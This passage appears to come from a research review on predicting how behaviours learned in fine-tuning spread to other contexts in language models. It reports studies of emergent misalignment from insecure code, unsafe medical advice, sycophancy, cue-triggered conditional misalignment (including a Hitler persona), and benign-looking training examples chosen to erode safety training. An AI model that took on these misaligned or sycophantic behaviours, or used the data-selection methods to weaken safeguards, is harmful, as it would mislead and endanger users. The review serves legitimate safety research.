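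The New York forecast failed for a reason unrelated to the teacher's preference. Fine-tuning on a control dataset from a teacher without the preference lowered the rate at which the model named New York even further, to 0.8%. Something about training on these short answers made the model name New York less often, and this effect was not visible in the averaged activations. The New York data did raise the rate by 2.6 points compared with the control.

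The choice of α makes the results look more predictive than they are. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the one that gave the best result. Their appendix describes this as choosing the strongest setting at which the model still writes coherently and shows the behaviour most. A developer could follow that rule without knowing the outcome, but would never predict a decrease, because α = 0 reproduces the original model and the rule selects the value with the highest rate of the behaviour.

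The strength α can also be raised only a little before the forecasts fail. With an average over 32 Reagan examples, the model named Reagan in 9.4% of answers at α = 0, 18.8% at α = 1 and 21.4% at α = 2. At α = 3 the rate fell to 3.2%, because settings this strong make the model produce repetitive nonsense. No setting came near 98.4%. Averaging over four examples gave almost the same forecasts as averaging over 256, so the method needs few examples, but it also takes no account of how much training the model will receive, which in this case was fine-tuning on 8,747 examples.

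Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe responses to 200 prompts designed to get around its safety training. The original rate was 40.75%.

| Fine-tuning data | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign instructions without safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Benign instructions with safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

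All four rates rose, as forecast, though the method for choosing α made a forecast of increases likely whatever the data. The forecast order was mostly wrong, with a rank correlation of −0.6 between forecast and outcome. Both sets of instructions were forecast to do more damage than both sets of code, but they did less. A developer using these forecasts to pick the safest dataset would have chosen the insecure code.

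For Qwen3-14B and the panda data, the forecast took 449 seconds on one graphics processor and fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds. At this scale, a developer could fine-tune the model and test it directly. The time saved would matter more for a larger model, but the method needs access to the activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Chen and colleagues could not run it because many of the models in their test set were proprietary. The closest substitute they could compute was how often the original model already chose the misaligned answer. On its own, this measure had an AUROC of 0.410, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

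### Benign examples that resemble harmful ones

Using similarity to find risky training data is an older idea. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson looked for harmless examples that weaken a model's safety training. They searched ordinary instruction data for the harmless examples closest to a set of harmful ones. One version of the search measured closeness by the cosine similarity between representations. Another used gradients, and also favoured examples whose gradients were far from those of safe responses.

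In *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on 100 benign examples chosen by the gradient version of this method raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The chosen examples were often lists, bullet points and mathematics questions, which a person checking for dangerous content would not flag.

This is good evidence that closeness inside the model can reveal a risk that is not visible in the text. But the 100 examples are extreme cases from a large collection, so the result does not show that similarity can rank ordinary datasets. The size of the effect also varies. The two sets of benign instructions that Wang and colleagues' safety test took from this line of work raised Qwen3-14B's unsafe rate by only 1.1 and 4.1 points. Springer and colleagues' comparison of full fine-tuning and LoRA showed that the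 training method matters too.

Reddy and colleagues developed a faster version that can process a full-scale fine-tuning dataset. It computes gradients only for the last four blocks of layers and stores them in compressed form. They applied it to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples, computing the gradients with the original Qwen3-0.6B and using 43,469 unsafe responses as the target. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses, and fine-tuned three other small models on the rest.

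An automated attack that adds a misleading string of tokens to harmful requests succeeded less often against these models. Its success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the examples that a language model rated least safe left the rates almost unchanged, and the earlier gradient method was also less effective. Removing more data did not always help, since removing 40% brought Llama's rate back up to 39%.

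The gradients came from a model that had not yet been trained on the data, so they provided usable information about safety before fine-tuning began. They identified which examples to remove but did not predict how often an attack would succeed.

### Tracing emergent misalignment with gradients

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients link insecure code to the harmful answers models give after training on it. They took two models fine-tuned on insecure code, collected each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and computed the gradients of those answers. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers.

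They report the result as AUC (another name for AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. A value below 0.5 means the secure examples tend to score higher.

| Model | Gradients before fine-tuning | Gradients after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The connection is strong in the fine-tuned Mistral model and weak in the fine-tuned Qwen model, but a forecast made before fine-tuning can use only the original model. The insecure example scored higher in 55% of pairs in the original Qwen model and in only 43% in the original Mistral model. A developer who used the Mistral scores to filter the data before training would have removed more secure code than insecure code.

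A weak signal in single examples could add up over a dataset, because fine-tuning combines the effects of thousands of examples. With 6,000 examples of each kind, chance alone would rarely move an AUC more than 0.01 from 0.5, so both values probably reflect real differences between the two datasets. But the difference in Mistral has the wrong sign, and adding up more examples would not correct that.

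Even the figures for the original models depend on harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, which a forecaster would not have before fine-tuning. Another model's harmful answers are not a reliable substitute. The fine-tuned Mistral model's AUC was still 0.832 with answers from Qwen, but the fine-tuned Qwen model's AUC fell to 0.247 with answers from Mistral.

These results are a problem for any forecast that assumes the original model's gradients stay roughly the same during training. They do not directly test Awasthi and colleagues' gradient-overlap theorem, because the compressed gradients cover only the last few layers and may miss overlap elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and general harm is less direct than the one they used to filter Tulu 3, and so depends more on the particular model and its training.

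### How linearly a model represents what it knows

The strongest correlations with behaviour after fine-tuning come from a more controlled setting. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) built new facts on top of facts that a model had already learned, such as that Paris is in Europe and Tokyo is in Asia. They gave each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned the model to answer "crab" for Paris and "zebra" for Tokyo, without mentioning continents. They then asked about places left out of the training, such as Munich. A model that answers "crab" has extended the new facts using what it had already learned about where Munich is.

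They did this for 70 relations, such as the continent of a place or the headquarters of a company, in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they scored how linearly readable each relation was. For the continent relation, they took the model's activation vector for each place in the training set, reduced it to 16 numbers, and trained a linear classifier to predict the continent from them. The score is the classifier's accuracy on places it was not trained on, minus the accuracy from always guessing the most common continent.

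Within each model, this score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the left-out subjects, so it accounted for roughly 76% to 85% of the variation in accuracy between relations. In the model tested most, choosing new random labels and training again hardly changed the correlation.

The number of possible answers could have produced such a correlation, as the number of classes did for LEEP. Mehri and Schütze controlled for this, and the correlation remained between 0.77 and 0.88. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 when they also controlled for the number of training subjects, how often the subjects appear in pretraining text, and how well the original model could recall the facts. Recall alone was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, so a model can recall a fact reliably without being able to use it in further inferences.

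Linear readability depends on whether subjects with the same answer lie together in the model's representations, not on the distance between contexts. For each relation, the training and left-out subjects come from the same pool, so the distance between them should be close to zero and could not explain why some relations generalize better than others. Readability can differ even between relations with the same subjects, such as the six that map the same 300 towns to different properties, including region, official language and population. Because it depends on the answers as well as the representations, readability is closer to transferability scores such as LogME, which also combine a model's representations with labels.

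To forecast spread this way, a developer would need to know which property the model will use to extend the training examples. Mehri and Schütze's random labels followed only one known relation at a time, but ordinary fine-tuning data usually fit several patterns, as the goblin examples did. A developer could measure how linearly readable each pattern is, but the experiment does not show that a model will use the most readable one.

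The models' mistakes offer some indirect evidence that it might. When a fine-tuned model answered "zebra" for Munich, Mehri and Schütze translated the answer back to Asia and checked whether the linear classifier had also ranked Asia highly for Munich. The classifier's top three guesses included the wrong answer in 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. The original model's top three answers included it in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

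## Forecasts made from behaviour measured after fine-tuning

The forecasts in the previous section used only the training data and the model before fine-tuning. A developer can instead fine-tune first, measure how often the behaviour occurs in the training context, and use that rate to estimate how often it occurs elsewhere. This works if the two rates have a stable relationship across models. The method, which comes from research on image classifiers, is the main alternative to representational distance.

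### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on images like its training images and on images from a different source. For many pairs of image collections, all the models' results fell almost exactly on one line, so a model's accuracy on the familiar images predicted its accuracy on the new ones, even where the new accuracy was much lower.

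The line is straightest after a change of scale. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, replaces a rate with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 10% into −1.28, and like log-odds it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The relationship is then

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = intercept + slope × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training context)

Suppose the intercept is −0.5 and the slope is 0.8. A rate of 90% in the training context becomes 1.28, the formula turns this into 0.53, and converting back gives a rate of 70% elsewhere.

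| Rate in training context | Probit | Probit elsewhere | Rate elsewhere | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.53 | 6% | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% | 19 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.53 | 70% | 20 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.36 | 91% | 8 |

The last column shows the behaviour's narrowness when there is only one other context. It ranges from 4 to 20 points on a single line, depending on how strongly the model learned the behaviour. Comparisons of narrowness between training prompts, such as those by Zhao and colleagues, can therefore reflect differences in learning as well as in spread.

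The line had an R-squared of 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Training for longer or on more data moved models along the line without changing it. But no such line appeared for tissue slides from a new hospital, where models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95%. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, R-squared was 0.44, and it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Pretraining on other images shifted the line for wildlife photographs but not for satellite photographs.

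Distance-based theory does not predict these lines. Its bounds limit the gap between two accuracies, so they predict the new accuracy precisely only when it is nearly equal to the old one. Miller and colleagues found new accuracies that were clearly different from the old ones but still predictable.

They also analysed a simple case in which each of two classes is a bell-shaped cloud of points. The shift to new data multiplies the separation of the clouds' centres by one factor and the clouds' spread by another, and pushes the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the slope of the line is the first factor divided by the second. The random push hardly matters when the inputs have many dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, pushing each centre by a full standard deviation would, with 95% probability, change an accuracy of 90% by no more than about half a percentage point. This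 suggests that a distance would have to measure how the separation changes relative to the spread. A distance between the old and new centres would also include the whole random push.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to find the line for neural networks without labels from the new domain. When accuracy follows a line, the rate at which two networks give the same answer does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Like predictions from a model's confidence, this method requires trained models. Avoiding labels would help little with spread, because a language model can usually judge whether an answer shows the behaviour, and it is harder to know which contexts to test.

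### The same line for unsafe advice and sycophancy

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues looked for such lines in five fine-tuned language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on unsafe answers to questions about medicine or extreme sports, then measured unsafe answers in both domains and in cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself and social advice. Separately, they trained the models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then measured sycophancy in those domains and in finance, security and sports. They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², and for one model also the batch size, the number of examples and the number of passes through them.

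In the main analysis, a single line fitted to all five models had an R-squared of at least 0.9 for each of the 14 pairs of domains. Part of this close fit comes from the range of learning rates. A model barely changes at the lowest learning rates and learns the behaviour thoroughly at higher ones, so the behaviour's rates in the two domains rise together from near their starting values. Almost any behaviour that spreads at all would therefore produce a strong correlation.

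As a harder test, the researchers fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. They also included four more pairs of domains for sycophancy.

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 50 | 40 |
| Median R-squared on the held-out model | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative R-squared | 7 | 0 |
| Median typical error, in percentage points | 10.1 | 9.9 |

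The typical errors are almost equal, but the R-squared values differ because R-squared also depends on how much the rates vary. A forecast with an error of 10 points can still distinguish a model that usually gives unsafe advice from one that rarely does. Holding out both Qwen models together, so that no closely related model remained, lowered the medians only slightly, to 0.65 and 0.92.

Most of the clear exceptions the paper describes involve OLMo-3-7B. After training on extreme sports, OLMo had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. If the rate of unsafe sports advice rose from 50% to 90% and the rate of unsafe medical advice started at 20%, the medical rate would rise to 26% with OLMo's slope and to between 37% and 50% with the others. For cooking questions, the line fitted to the other models predicted OLMo's rates with an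 R-squared of −6.81, partly because those rates barely varied.

The level of the line also depends on the criteria used to judge the answers. Of more than 500,000 answers about medicine and do-it-yourself, 25.4% were unsafe by the paper's own criteria and only 4.3% by those of Betley and colleagues. Both sets of criteria produced roughly straight lines, but a developer could not use a line fitted with one set to make a forecast from a rate measured with the other.

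The contexts were also alike in that nearly all the questions were requests for advice. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread less between kinds of request than between topics, so lines from advice to summaries or code could be quite different.

### What moves the line

Most of the usual training choices moved models along the line, with little change in its slope. The slopes for Qwen2.5-14B differed by at most 0.13, both across strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Developers who use these settings to reduce spread therefore mostly do so by teaching the behaviour less well.

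Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They tried several learning-rate schedules and looked for a run that had both a lower training loss and better-aligned answers than another. The largest alignment advantage they found in such a run shrank as they evaluated more answers, so it was probably noise.

A line fitted to results from ordinary fine-tuning could show whether an intervention reduces spread or only weakens learning. For example, Bakman and colleagues' intervention reduced misalignment but also weakened learning. If their models fell below the line, weaker learning would not fully explain the drop in misalignment.

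The choice of layers did change the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers and froze the rest. From medical to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

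A lower slope does not always mean less spread. In the worked example, halving the slope to 0.4 lowers the rate elsewhere from 70% to 51% when the rate in the training context is 90%, but raises it from 6% to 16% when the rate in the training context is 10%. The researchers therefore also compared runs whose rates in the training domain were within two points. Training the last layers led to fewer unsafe answers elsewhere in 63% of 1,450 comparisons, with a median difference of 2 points. Where both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain, training the last layers led to fewer elsewhere in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points. The benefit thus appears mainly once a model has learned the behaviour well.

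Sycophancy spread almost completely to all the other domains. Its rate there was about the same as in the training domain, whichever layers the researchers trained. This leaves little difference in spread for a distance between domains to predict.

The tangent kernel might predict the effect of depth because it is a sum over the trained layers, whereas the distance between medical and do-it-yourself questions in the original model is the same whichever layers a developer plans to train. Mukherjee and colleagues did not compute the kernel, and they leave the cause of the effect open. When they added an unsafe direction to the activations at one layer at a time, they got the most unsafe answers from the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where adding a direction most easily produces unsafe advice are therefore not simply the ones where training spreads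 that advice furthest.

### What a distance could add

Each ordered pair of contexts needs its own line, so 100 contexts require 9,900 lines. Fitting a line requires models already fine-tuned in the first context and tested in the second. By then the developer has test questions for the second context, and it is usually simpler to ask the new model those questions than to estimate its answers. The line is more useful for planning, since it shows how much spread to expect at each level of learning. A developer cannot use it to find spread to a context that nobody thought to test. For example, a developer training a model on recipes would probably not have thought to test it on the maritime industry.

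A distance would fill this gap if it predicted the slope and intercept for a pair of contexts before anyone fine-tuned a model on that pair. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether any distance does this, and their data would allow only a weak test because the ten pairs for unsafe advice involve just two training domains. Li and colleagues did not test slopes or intercepts either; they related distance to a finished model's answers to different questions. Zhao and colleagues' distance to the default persona comes closer, but narrowness mixes the slope and intercept with how strongly the model learned the behaviour.

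A better test would fit lines for many pairs of contexts, use distance to predict the lines for pairs left out, and compare those predictions with a single average line used for every pair. For sycophancy, where all the lines lie close together, the average line would be hard to improve on.

### Training length, model size and pretraining checkpoint

Even a perfect measure of the distance between two contexts would leave out much of what determines spread. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure version when completing 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned in both training runs.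 Three other models were misaligned in only one run, so the same data and original model can lead to different results.

Stopping training early often avoided misalignment. Seven runs produced misalignment, and in five of them an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the final skill at writing insecure code without significant misalignment. In the other two, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had 75% and 87% of the final skill. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints are not available, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

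These results need not conflict with the finding that longer training only moves models along a line, because a steady rise in probits, as in log-odds, can look sudden in percentage points. On a line with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −3 in probits, an increase from 97% to 99.5% in the training context raises the rate elsewhere from 7% to 17%. The model would seem to have finished learning the task before it became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein did not fit such lines, so this is only a possible explanation.

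Early stopping was much less effective for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after only 39% of their progress on the training task, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the skill without misalignment. The researchers attribute the difference to medical advice being closer in meaning than code to test sentences about safety and harm. This is some evidence that closeness affects how early a behaviour spreads, though they did not measure a distance.

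Larger models were more susceptible to misalignment. Its correlation with size was 0.67 for insecure code, across the 12 open models and GPT-4o (whose size is an estimate), and 0.90 for medical advice. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among eight models, but none had more than 70 billion parameters, and the correlation for code came mainly from models above 200 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion, so it is unclear whether their lines hold for the models most prone to misalignment.

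How widely a behaviour spreads also depends on what the model already knows. In the artificial tasks of Askin and colleagues, the misaligned rule spread to more domains when the model had mastered the task beforehand. This pattern is based on only six tasks.

Spread can even change direction during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the OLMo 3 models and fine-tuned each one on the same insecure code. Some became more likely to choose misaligned answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely, with the effect switching sign repeatedly as pretraining progressed.

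Other abilities appeared and disappeared just as abruptly. In one test, the worked examples in the prompt were sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining.

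A distance computed from text would be the same for all these checkpoints. Wen and colleagues suspect that the representations behind this kind of generalization break down and recover, so a distance computed from activations might change from one checkpoint to another. They did not test whether any measurement of the representations predicts the sign of the effect. Until someone tests this, a distance or a fitted line from one version of a model is uncertain evidence about the next, even if both versions perform equally well on benchmarks.

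### Misalignment that appears only under certain cues

A line fitted to standard test questions can also miss misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the rate under that system prompt was still 22.3%.

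On some questions, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose further. Repeated training runs indicated that this was not noise. A forecast based on the amount of insecure code would be wrong on these questions.

Training on recipes for poisoned fish dishes gave a similar result. When these recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. Later training on good data reduces conditional misalignment but does not fully remove it. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without that prompt.

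One of these results qualifies Betley and colleagues' control in which the user had asked for the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

Some cues are much harder to guess. Another experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, the fine-tuned models almost never gave their name as Hitler, but they did so at substantial rates when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. Under a prompt to be funny when roleplaying, the rate was 0% in some training runs and 90%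 in others.

Representational distance could still help find cues that are more consistent between runs, since many of them resemble the training prompts in wording or format. But the usual calculation would need to change. Li and colleagues compare each question with the average of all the training prompts, and in a dataset with 5% insecure code, that average mostly reflects the other 95%. A developer would have to compare possible cues with small groups of similar training examples, without knowing in advance which group contains the harmful ones.
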